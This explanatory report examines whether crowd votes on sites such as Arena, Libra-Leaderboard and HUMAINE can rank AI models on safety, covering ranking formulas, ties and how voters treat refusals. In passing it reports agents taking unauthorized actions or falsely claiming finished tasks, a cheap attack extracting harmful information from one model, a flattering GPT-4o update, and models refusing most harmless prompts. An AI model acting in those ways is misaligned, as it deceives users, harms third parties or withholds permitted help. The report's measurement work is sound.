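# Can crowdsourced pairwise votes reliably rank AI models on safety?

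## How an arena turns votes into a ranking

An arena is a public website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one. A statistical formula then turns millions of these votes into a ranking from the strongest model to the weakest. The best-known arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, which was called LMArena for a while and is now called Arena. Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion and reports tens of millions of visitors a month, according to a Chinese news item, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on its text leaderboard alone.

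The method grew out of two problems with benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. Most benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, and nobody can write an answer key for a request to reword an awkward letter. A public question set can also leak into the text that developers train their models on. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) stressed this second weakness when they described the site's design in *Chatbot Arena*. Both problems mostly go away if users bring their own questions and judge the answers themselves.

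In its October announcement, Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and said it was taking on that role, IT之家 reported. Arena became known for ranking models by votes, which raises the question of whether people could vote on safety too. The answer depends largely on what a single vote contains and how Arena calculates a ranking from the votes.

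### One battle

A visitor to Chatbot Arena once asked for five suggestions on how to write software with fewer bugs. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a progress report by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, includes the request as a sample prompt. The site sends the prompt to two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. The visitor can keep chatting with both until one seems better, then votes for either model, a tie, or "both are bad." The site reveals the names only after the vote. Each such comparison is called a battle. Chiang and colleagues discard any battle in which the name of a model or its maker appears in the conversation, because the vote is no longer blind.

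The only guidance visitors get is an instruction in Arena's *How It Works* to "decide which answer best fits your needs". Chiang and colleagues deliberately left out a grading rubric because they reasoned that a large crowd would never apply one consistently, whereas anybody can compare two answers. As a result, a vote records which answer somebody chose but not why. Somebody who liked the left-hand list of tips because it was shorter leaves the same record as somebody who spotted a mistake in the right-hand one.

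Under the current rules in Arena's *FAQ*, only blind votes count toward the leaderboard, and one person may cast as many as they like. Developers may also enter unreleased models under codenames.

### From votes to scores

At the launch, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, wanted a "unique order" for all models: given any two, the site should be able to tell which ranks higher or whether they tie. They borrowed the Elo system from chess, which moves points from loser to winner after every game. Chess players improve and fade, so Elo gives recent games more weight. A released AI model mostly stays as it is, though, and the site had every past battle on file. In December 2023 LMSYS therefore switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the whole history at once and ignores the order of the battles. Its formula is short:

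P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Here P(A beats B) is the probability that a voter prefers model A's answer to model B's, s_A and s_B are the models' strengths, and e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. When the strengths are equal, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. As A's advantage grows, the probability approaches one.

Leaderboards show these strengths on a scale that looks like chess ratings. One unit of strength becomes 400 / ln 10 points, or about 174, and a constant added to every model brings the numbers into a familiar range. With R_A and R_B for the resulting arena scores, the formula becomes:

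P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model with a 400-point lead over another has ten-to-one odds of winning a battle between them, so it is expected to win 91% of the time. A 100-point lead corresponds to 64%, and a 15-point lead to about 52%.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, so a score of 1,500 means nothing by itself. This limits a safety ranking, which could at best show which of two models is safer. If every model on the board became more dangerous to the same degree, the scores would stay the same.

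A program fits the scores to the votes that visitors have already cast. Any set of scores implies a probability for the actual outcome of each vote, and the program assigns that vote a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability. If the winner had a 64% chance, the penalty is 0.45. If the underdog won with a 36% chance, the penalty is 1.02. The program repeatedly adjusts all the scores together to make the total penalty as small as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

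If model A wins 64 of 100 battles against model B, the best-fitting lead is 100 points. Suppose B also wins 64 of 100 battles against a third model, C. A's lead over C should then be 200 points, which implies 76 wins in 100 battles. If A wins only 60, no three scores can match all the results. The best-fitting scores put A about 57 points above B, and B about 57 above C. Those gaps imply 58 wins for A over B, 58 for B over C and 66 for A over C, compared with the actual 64, 64 and 60. The three published scores alone would not show this mismatch.

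The live system has a few additions. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. The site pairs closely matched models more often, because those are the hardest to separate, and Chiang and colleagues weight each vote to correct for the uneven pairing. Arena also adjusts scores for the style of the answers. In May 2026 it began counting battles that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. It found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left of the screen, so it added a term to the formula to account for that bias (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

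The vote about software bugs barely changes a model's score. If the model has 27,000 votes, one extra win against an equally rated opponent adds roughly a hundredth of a point.

### How close the top is

A score based on a finite number of votes depends partly on chance, so a leaderboard shows a confidence interval, the ± after the score. One way to calculate the interval is the bootstrap, which draws a new set of votes at random from the old set, with repeats allowed, and refits the scores. Repeating this many times shows how much the scores vary. Chiang and colleagues compared the bootstrap with a direct formula, the "sandwich" estimate, and chose the sandwich because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. LMArena's published code for its live boards also computes intervals directly, and its worked example uses a 95% level. Loosely, if visitors could cast all their votes afresh many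 times, 95 of every 100 such intervals would contain the score that best fits an unlimited number of votes.

Given enough votes, the sandwich estimate stays correct even when the Bradley-Terry formula only approximates how people choose. In that case, it measures how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting score. A narrow interval doesn't show that one score per model is a good description of people's choices.

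IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists the top ten models on the text leaderboard for August 31 to September 6, 2026. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Listed rank | Model | Arena score | Votes | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ±5 | 27,189 | 1502–1512 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1505 ±4 | 72,099 | 1501–1509 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1504 ±11 | 2,906 | 1493–1515 |
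| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | 1502 ±4 | 60,103 | 1498–1506 |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1499 ±10 | 3,240 | 1489–1509 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 ±3 | 76,015 | 1495–1501 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1494 ±4 | 61,238 | 1490–1498 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 1494 ±9 | 5,125 | 1485–1503 |
| 9 | Claude Opus 5 (high) | 1493 ±5 | 35,174 | 1488–1498 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1492 ±5 | 24,064 | 1487–1497 |

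The two-point gap between first and second place means voters would prefer the leader in 50.3% of battles. Against the tenth-place model, which is 15 points behind, they would prefer the leader in 52%.

Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank to show this uncertainty. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Two models tie if their spreads overlap. By these definitions, six of the ten models in the table could be the true number one, including the one in eighth place, and the leader could be as low as sixth.

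Eleven weeks later, on November 22, the top four models on Arena were three of Google's Gemini 4 models and Meta's Muse Wonder, with scores of 1,527, 1,520, 1,512 and 1,512. Claude Fable 5 had slipped to sixth. With a lead of seven points, the new top model would be expected to win about 51% of its battles against the runner-up. The ranking therefore separates strong models from weak ones very well but barely distinguishes among the strongest.

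### What the method assumes

The formula simplifies by giving each model one strength for every voter and every prompt. Chiang and colleagues compared an early GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on samples of 30 prompts from different topics, with a newer GPT-4 as the judge. The older GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. An overall score averages over such differences, in proportions that depend on what visitors ask. The current board shows a milder difference between topics. Prompts about software and IT account for about a third of the votes, and Arena (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.7 (high) fifth on those prompts and tenth overall. The score also averages over differences between voters. If half the voters thought a blunt answer about drugs was responsible and the other half thought it was reckless, the model would get a middling score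 that described neither group's view.

The calculation also treats every vote as an honest, independent judgement. A hundred votes from one enthusiast count as much as a hundred votes from a hundred people, although they probably contain less information. Arena filters out some odd voting patterns, but the formula itself cannot distinguish a sincere vote from one cast to raise a favourite model's ranking.

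The prompts also need to resemble the use that the ranking is meant to inform. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the conversations were in English. More importantly for safety, an automatic filter flagged only 3% of user requests as unsafe. If that share still held, a newly listed model with about 3,000 votes would have about 90 battles on risky prompts. A score from 90 battles between evenly matched models has an interval of about ±70 points, which is nearly five times the gap between first and tenth place in September. A safety ranking built from ordinary traffic would therefore have too little evidence even if every voter judged well.

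Last, the method needs preferences to form a consistent order. Suppose voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in 60 of 100 battles. The fit gives all three models the same score and predicts an even contest for every pair. Three equally good models would get the same result, so distinguishing the two cases takes separate tests.

### What the experts agreed with

The main evidence that crowd votes are meaningful comes from an experiment by Chiang and colleagues. They drew 160 battles at random from two match-ups, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B and GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and had experts judge them again. The experts, who were Berkeley graduate students, saw the answers without model names, were told to check facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

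| Agreement between | GPT-4-Turbo v. Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo v. GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |

The crowd and the experts agreed fairly well. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo match-up, the crowd agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did. Where the crowd did worse, the researchers mostly blamed visitors who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

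Those misses tended to favor the weaker model. GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of the crowd's votes against Llama-2-13B, while the two experts gave it 89.4% and 86.9%. On the arena scale, that is a lead of about 250 points with the crowd and about 330 to 370 with the experts. The crowd ranked the two models correctly but understated the gap, at least partly because people missed errors. Both match-ups were also lopsided. They show that a crowd can tell a strong model from a clearly weaker one, but they are weak evidence about the contests at the top of today's board, which are won with 52% of the vote.

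The experiment also had the crowd and the experts judge which answer was better in general, not which was safer. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that their study of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, "concentrates on assessing the helpfulness of LLMs but overlooks their safety aspects". They added that a parallel mechanism for safety was possible and necessary.

### Reliable, valid, and three kinds of safe

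A ranking is unreliable if repeating the measurement or changing a few votes would give a different order, and invalid if it does not measure what people say it measures. Confidence intervals cover only the unreliability that comes from chance. In 2023, LMSYS made a small check for another source of unreliability. The March version of GPT-4 had scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, possibly because the site's users had changed in between. LMSYS put the March version back online, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well against other models. This is evidence that the score was reliable, but not that the March version was safer. A hundred times as many votes would shrink the intervals at the top of the board to a fraction of a point, but the scores would still measure which answers visitors like.

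Validity for safety also depends on what "safe" means, and people use the word for at least three things.

Safety often means declining harmful requests. For example, if someone asks for a convincing phishing email, the safe model refuses. In an arena, the person who made the request also judges the responses, and that person usually wanted the email. The people the refusal protects don't get a vote. Refusing too much is also a fault, since a model that refused every request would be safe in this sense but useless.

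Safety can also mean not harming an ordinary user, such as someone who asks in good faith about a drug dose or describes a bad plan and hopes for encouragement. Here the voter is the person at risk, so the safe answer is in the voter's interest, but the voter may not be able to tell which answer is safe. A wrong dose in a confident, well-organised answer looks much like a right one, and the visitors in the Berkeley experiment missed factual errors that experts with a search engine caught. Some harms also appear only weeks after the vote.

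The newest use of the word "safety" concerns agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A safe agent does not act beyond its instructions. When Arena introduced its Alignment Index on October 8, 2026, it looked for three kinds of failure: unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. IT之家 describes these as doing things the user did not ask for, crediting statements or facts to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished a task when it is not finished. Two finished answers show little of this behaviour, and Arena looks for it in the records of real agent sessions.

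## Two leaderboards that asked people about safety: Libra-Leaderboard and HUMAINE

Arena asks its visitors only which answer is better, but two other leaderboards ask about safety. LibrAI, a start-up in Abu Dhabi, launched Libra-Leaderboard in late 2024 and invited visitors to attack two chatbots and vote for the safer one. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, runs HUMAINE, where more than 23,000 people have compared chatbots on several qualities, including safety. LibrAI does not appear to have published a ranking from its safety votes. Prolific published one, but participants called a tie on safety in 65% of comparisons.

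### Libra's safety arena

*Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) combines a set of automatic safety tests with a "Safety Arena" for human voters. In the arena, a visitor types a prompt and can apply one or more of 12 built-in modifications that make it harder for a model to refuse, such as forbidding it to apologise or add a disclaimer. Two anonymous models answer, and the visitor says which was more helpful and which was safer, choosing A, B or a tie each time. The visitor can also carry on talking to either model.

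This design avoids two problems with Chatbot Arena. Ordinary visitors rarely send risky prompts, so Libra gives them tools to create some. Libra also lets them rate safety and helpfulness separately, so someone who wanted a phishing email can mark a refusal as safer but less helpful.

The safety question can still be hard to answer. When both models refuse a request, the vote may depend on tone. In the conference version of the paper, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) show a sample battle in which a user asks for Bloomberg's internal legal documents. Both models refuse in almost the same words. The saved record lists the first as more helpful and the second as safer, perhaps because the second adds a remark about respecting privacy.

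Each question has a button next to it for an AI analysis of the two answers. The analysis could help beginners who don't know what to look for. But if many visitors followed it, the votes would partly measure the AI's judgment.

The published safety scores came from the automatic tests. Li and colleagues assembled 57 datasets covering openly risky requests, disguised attacks, conflicting instructions and harmless requests that an over-cautious model might decline. Text-matching rules, trained classifiers and other AI models graded the answers. The first release covered 26 models, whose average safety scores ranged from 0.55 for Mistral-7B to 0.90 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

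Libra then joins safety and capability in one overall score. If x is the safety score and y the capability score, both between 0 and 1, the formula is:

Overall = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

The square root measures how far the model is from a perfect score on both safety and capability. A model with 0.7 on each gets 0.70 overall. A model with 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other has the same average but gets only 0.64. Haonan Li, LibrAI's technology chief, said in *Highlighting LLM safety* (2025), an article by MBZUAI, the university that hosts LibrAI, that models should be trying to close the gap between the two scores. But a model can still raise its overall score by widening the gap. If a model at 0.7 on both raises its capability to 0.9, its overall score rises to 0.78. A model with 0.9 for safety and 0.7 for capability also gets 0.78, so anyone interested in safety has to look at the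 separate safety score.

Li and colleagues planned to include the arena's votes in the model scores, but a footnote explained that the first release left them out because the arena had only just opened and had not gathered enough data. They gave no vote count. Haonan Li told MBZUAI in February 2025 that the leaderboard reflected users' choices, but the conference version of the paper in April still carried the footnote. No vote-based safety ranking seems to have followed, and it is unclear whether the arena is still running. Votes may have been scarce because few people arrive with an attack they need to try out, whereas Chatbot Arena's visitors bring questions they already want answered.

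### How HUMAINE works

Prolific paid people to vote, which solved the shortage of voters. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain at £9 an hour to compare 28 models. They balanced the sample across 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country. Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

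Participants picked their own topic, and the site sent each message they typed to two anonymous models at the same time. The conversation had to last at least three turns, and the task typically took about 15 minutes. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly. Anyone with three warnings had to leave the study, which happened to less than 1.6% of the sample.

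At the end, participants answered five questions about the pair:

- Which model did the task better and reasoned better?
- Which communicated better?
- Which kept the conversation flowing and adapted to it better?
- Which was better on "Trust, Ethics & Safety"?
- Which was the overall winner?

Participants could choose either model or a tie on each question. The fourth question covers reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety together, so a participant might pick a model because it sounded honest about its sources rather than because it refused to help a fraudster.

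To turn the answers into a ranking, Petrova and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, a version of the Bradley-Terry model with room for ties:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

Here η (eta) is model A's advantage over model B, and ν (nu) measures how readily people call a tie on that question. Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to one. When two models are equally good, η is zero and the chance of a tie is ν / (ν + 2). A tie rate of 10% between equal models means ν is about 0.2, and a tie rate of 65% means ν is about 3.7.

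The advantage η also depends on who is voting. Each model has a general strength plus small adjustments for the voter's age group, ethnicity and politics. When a group's votes show no clear pattern, the method shrinks that group's adjustment towards zero, so that a few unusual votes can't create a false difference between age groups.

A balanced sample deliberately overrepresents small groups, so the researchers weight each group's adjustment by its share of the population in the census. If young adults make up a third of the sample but a quarter of the population, a model's extra appeal to them gets a weight of one quarter in the national score. The published score is a model's expected points total if it were compared once with every other model, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

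### What ties do to a ranking

Participants called a tie in only 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. By July 2026 the leaderboard had grown to 54 models. Bhatia's *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (2026), an article for Prolific, reports that the trust and ethics question still separated models far less than the other questions did, with most match-ups on it close to 50-50.

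Ties weaken a ranking because they don't favor either model. When two models are nearly even, a vote for A raises the estimate of A's lead, a vote for B lowers it, and a tie leaves it about the same. The precision of the estimate therefore depends on the number of decisive votes. The table shows this for 1,000 comparisons between two models.

| | Overall winner, 10% ties | Trust, ethics and safety, 65% ties |
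|---|---|---|
| Decisive votes | 900 | 350 |
| 95% interval around a lead near zero, on the arena scale | ±23 | ±36 |
| Points for a model that wins two thirds of the decisive votes | 650 | 558 |

The interval on the safety question is 1.6 times as wide, and narrowing it to match would take about 2.6 times as many comparisons. Ties also bring the scores closer together, as the last row shows, because every tie gives half a point to each side. According to Bhatia, about 1,100 comparisons per model are enough to place a new model in a tier of the overall ranking but not to determine its exact rank. At a 65% tie rate, those 1,100 comparisons would contain only 385 decisive votes about safety, spread over many opponents.

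The top of the safety ranking has been less stable than the top of the overall ranking. At launch, Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a 97% chance of being the best model overall. On trust, ethics and safety, xAI's Grok-3 had a small edge, which Prolific warned readers to treat with caution. Petrova and colleagues later analysed about 24,000 comparisons, up from 21,352, and included one more model. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed first overall and also came first on trust, ethics and safety. Changes in the analysis may have contributed to the switch, but the leader can also change easily when few votes are decisive.

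Reports of these rankings can make them sound much firmer than they are. In late 2025, VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing* described a "trust score" that rose from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro. The 69% is the chance that the model ranks first on the question, not the share of people who trusted it or the share of comparisons it won. At a tie rate of 65%, a model that won every decisive vote would win only 35% of its comparisons.

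The people who pick a winner instead of calling a tie may also be unusual. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a review of the data up to June 2026, found that a participant's own history was a much better predictor of this choice than demographics. A safety ranking from HUMAINE therefore gives extra influence to people who tend to pick a winner. Census weights don't correct for this, because they balance age, ethnicity and politics.

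### Equally safe, or hard to tell apart?

A tie could mean that the two models were equally safe in that conversation, or that one was less safe and the participant didn't notice. Prolific initially suggested that the leading models had reached a similar standard, or that the question often didn't apply. Petrova and colleagues also considered that safety may be inherently hard to judge in this kind of test.

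The topics suggest that the conversations raised few safety issues. An AI classifier labelled 71.5% of them as information seeking, and sport, cooking and technology were among the most common subjects. If two models both explain the offside rule correctly, a tie on safety is the right answer. Bhatia reports that about four in ten votes are ties even on task performance, where people presumably know what they wanted, and attributes this to both models handling everyday requests well.

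Ties would be more worrying in conversations about health (12.9% of the total) and requests for personal advice (10.5%), where a model can do real damage without looking bad. But even if all of those conversations had ended in ties, they would account for only about 23 of the 65 percentage points, so most ties must have come from other conversations. Some of those were risky too, such as questions about law, but the most common reason for a tie was probably that nothing dangerous came up.

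That makes the models equally safe on recipes and football, but not equally safe in general. Libra's automatic tests found large gaps among the models of 2024, and expert attacks still find large gaps today. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes an attack, developed for only $58, that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested. The testers found no such general attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that one would cost over $14,000. On HUMAINE, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 34th of 54 on trust and ethics. The two results are compatible because the attacks test determined misuse and HUMAINE covers everyday conversation. But someone who used the HUMAINE ranking to find a model that resists misuse would pass over one of the strongest.

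People seem able to judge unsafe behaviour when a conversation contains it. Prolific's *Alignment Leaderboard* ranks models without votes. It tests them for 37 behaviours in staged conversations, where a simulated user may flatter, pressure or try to trick them. An AI judge then scores the results from 1 to 5. To check the judge, Prolific had 50 people evaluate a sample of the responses, and their scores were within one point of the AI's 84% of the time. Agreement was much weaker on which specific failures had occurred, partly because those were less common. Still, the close scores suggest that whether people can judge safety, rather than calling everything a tie, depends a great deal on the choice of conversation.

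Voters do miss some differences, though, especially ones that take knowledge to spot. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared 26,804 blind votes by clinicians on answers from 13 models with clinicians' separate ratings of harmlessness and accuracy. The votes were a poor guide to clinical safety. The voters had medical training, so ignorance probably doesn't explain this. They were choosing the better answer, and an answer can be better in most respects while containing one dangerous recommendation. HUMAINE's participants did answer a question about safety, but most of them presumably had no medical training.

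Style can also mislead participants. Prolific found that they slightly disfavoured the answer whose confidence better matched the evidence. It also found a strong halo effect, in which a general impression of which model was better drove most of the answers to all five questions. Some decisive votes on safety therefore probably reflect which model people liked overall.

The halo effect has limits, since participants sometimes chose one model overall but preferred the other on trust, particularly in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion. At least some people notice a difference in trustworthiness between models, or think they do, when the subject is serious.

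Both explanations are therefore partly right, and the first probably accounts for more of the ties. Prolific could test this with data it already has by comparing the tie rate in medical conversations with the rate in conversations about cooking. If the rate were just as high for medicine, and doctors then found clear differences between the tied answers, voters would be missing those differences. One of Prolific's newer projects, HUMAINE Health, is close to this test. Prolific's *Leaderboards* describes it as a study of how the public judges health advice from AI and how the same models perform when practising clinicians check the advice.

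### Age, and who gets to vote

Model rankings in HUMAINE varied more with participants' age than with any other trait the researchers measured. Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group with its rank among all participants. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans over 55 and tenth among Britons over 55. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people. Older participants also chose a tie for overall winner more often (12.5%, against 9.7% for the youngest group).

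These figures concern general preference, so they don't show how far the generations disagree about safety. They are also a poor guide to how any individual will judge. Prolific later calculated that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in people's judgments. A slight preference shared by thousands of people can still move a model several places when the models around it have nearly the same score.

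This matters for open arenas because nobody knows how old their voters are. LMArena presented open voting as a virtue, on the grounds that everyone should be able to contribute to AI progress. Open voting does bring in many votes. In September 2026, the leading model on Arena's text leaderboard had about 25 times as many votes as a new model gets on HUMAINE. But volunteers bring their own interests, and software questions are far more common on Arena than on HUMAINE, where technical assistance accounts for fewer than 3% of conversations. If Arena's voters are also young, a model like Magistral could rank higher there than it would among the general public.

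Recruiting participants fixes part of this problem. Prolific knows roughly who its participants are and assigns the models they compare, which also makes it harder for an outsider to flood the vote. But its panel consists of people who sign up for paid studies, and HUMAINE covers only two countries. Prolific also has a commercial interest in arguing that open voting is flawed, because it sells access to recruited participants. The argument is sound, but recruiting a representative sample of the public doesn't ensure that voters can spot a wrong dose.

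For safety, the more useful advantage of paid participants is that an organiser can give them a task. Petrova and colleagues propose setting up comparisons on sensitive topics, ethical boundaries and high-stakes advice. Libra already has prompts for part of this, and Prolific can supply the participants. If the organisers also included some pairs where experts had already identified the unsafe answer, they could count how often voters called those pairs a tie.

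## What ordinary votes reward: refusals on Chatbot Arena and the GPT-4o update

Votes for the better answer could contain information about safety, even when voters aren't asked about it, if people tended to prefer safe answers. But voters on Chatbot Arena often marked models down for refusing on ethical grounds, even when an automatic filter had flagged the request as unsafe. People also like flattery, though the evidence for this is weaker in arena votes than in ChatGPT's user feedback, which contributed to a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

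### Refusals in 50,000 battles

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 Chatbot Arena battles in which the visitor sent one message and then voted. It left out longer conversations, about 14% of the data, partly because visitors may have used the later messages to get around a refusal.

Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which then sorted all the answers into five types. In an ethical refusal, the model declines a request for legal, moral or safety reasons. In a technical refusal, it declines because it is unable to help, for example when it can't look up today's gold price. In an ethical or technical disclaimer, the model mentions a concern but answers anyway, as when it says it doesn't encourage gambling and then supplies a betting formula. All other answers are ordinary. The classifier correctly classified about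 88% of the answers set aside for testing.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

Ethical refusals won 8% of their battles overall. Against ordinary answers, they won only 4%, while technical refusals won 13%. People seem to mind a model that won't answer more than one that says it can't. In many of the ties, both models probably refused.

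The raw win rates could mislead, because models that refuse often may also be worse in other ways, and refusals are usually short. Pasch therefore ran a regression that controlled for the two models, the length of their answers and how closely each answer matched the prompt in meaning. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal lowered it by 21.

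Even this doesn't prove that the refusal itself put voters off, as Kireyev (2026) notes in *RAW*. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one user's request and grant a nearly identical request from another user. Kireyev got closer to the cause by comparing how often users in each group sent another message. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal lowered the share of users who did so by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Leaving a conversation isn't the same as voting against an answer, but the result suggests that refusals do put some users off.

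### Which refusals voters minded less

In Pasch's data, refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 percentage points higher, perhaps because they gave reasons or offered an alternative. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment on how people react to chatbots' safety rules, found that people reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial help.

In the same experiment, the way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in participants' ratings of how ethically appropriate the response was, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%. Libra-Leaderboard's separate safety question may therefore not be enough to make voters reward a refusal when the request is harmful.

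Voters on Chatbot Arena took some account of the request when judging refusals. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags text about subjects such as violence, hate and crime. In the last column below, a tie counts as half a point.

| Prompt that met an ethical refusal | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Points per 100 battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unsafe | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% | 34 |
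| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% | 26 |

Refusals did best on prompts flagged for hate or illegal activity, where they won 15% to 17% of battles. Some of the difference from other prompts may arise because the opposing model was probably also more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, producing a tie.

These figures allow an estimate of how much refusing harmful requests lowers a model's arena score. Suppose a model is as good as its opponents on ordinary requests and refuses every harmful one. Suppose also that 30 of its 1,000 battles involve harmful requests, about the share that an automatic filter flagged in Chatbot Arena's early data. The model can expect 485 points from the other 970 battles. If its refusals do as well as those on flagged prompts in the table, it gets about 10 points from the 30 harmful requests, instead of the 15 it would get from an even record. Its total is about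 495 points out of 1,000, which lowers its arena score by three to four points.

That loss is small, but it is larger than the two-point gap between first and second place on Arena in September 2026, and more votes wouldn't correct it.

Ordinary traffic contains few risky prompts, but collecting more of them makes the problem worse if voters still only say which answer is better. On a board made up entirely of harmful requests, the same model would be about 115 points behind its opponents.

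Two other analyses of arena votes support the same conclusion. *EvalTree* (2025), a study of how to find models' weaknesses, looked at battles in which the moderation tool flagged only one answer as toxic. Voters preferred the flagged answer 51% of the time and the other answer 28% of the time, and the rest were ties. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, found that proprietary models generally gave better answers than open-source ones but also refused more often. Those refusals allowed weaker open-source models to compete effectively on risky prompts.

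### When a refusal deserves to lose

Voters are often right to mark a refusal down. In Pasch's data, the moderation tool didn't flag 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. These unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool misses some harmful prompts, so the true share of harmless ones is probably lower, but a user whose harmless request is refused has good reason to prefer the other model.

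Models also differ greatly in how often they refuse harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biology prompts that range from harmless to clearly dangerous. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. A biologist who asked a harmless question and voted for Grok over Kimi would be rewarding better judgement, with no loss of safety on the dangerous prompts.

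A general vote can therefore help identify models that refuse too much, but it is much worse at identifying those that refuse too little. In Pasch's data, refusals earned 26 points per 100 battles on unflagged prompts and 34 on flagged ones, so voters were somewhat more forgiving when the request looked unsafe. Both figures are below the 50 points that a model gets for an even record, so a developer who cared only about votes would do best to refuse nothing.

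The flagged categories include legal sexual and violent content that adults may have good reasons to ask for, such as a fight scene in a novel. Part of the preference for "toxic" answers is probably a preference for models that will write such scenes. The case against relying on voters is strongest for requests that could hurt someone else, and arena data contain few of these.

### People and AI judges

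AI judges penalized ethical refusals less than people did. In a companion study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch gave the same battles to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, and asked them to choose the better answer. The last two columns show by how many percentage points a refusal lowered the chance of winning. These estimates come from a regression that, unlike the first study's, did not account for which model wrote each answer.

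| Judge | Ethical refusals won | Lost | Tied | Penalty for an ethical refusal | Penalty for a technical refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 8% | 51% | 41% | 32 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 12 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 23 | 29 |

GPT-4o and the human voters penalised technical refusals equally, but GPT-4o rated ethical refusals more favourably than the voters did. The difference therefore doesn't extend to unhelpful answers in general. GPT-4o called fewer ties than people did on every type of answer. For ordinary answers, this raised the shares of wins and losses by about the same amount. For ethical refusals, it raised the share of wins by 23 percentage points and left the share of losses almost unchanged.

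Pasch calls this a "moderation bias" and declines to say whether the people or the models were right. Both are open to doubt, because the person who made the request usually wanted it granted, while the AI judges came from companies that train their models to refuse certain requests. Most of the refused prompts weren't flagged, so the AI judges may have approved some refusals of harmless requests. Replacing voters with AI judges would give refusals better scores without establishing which were justified.

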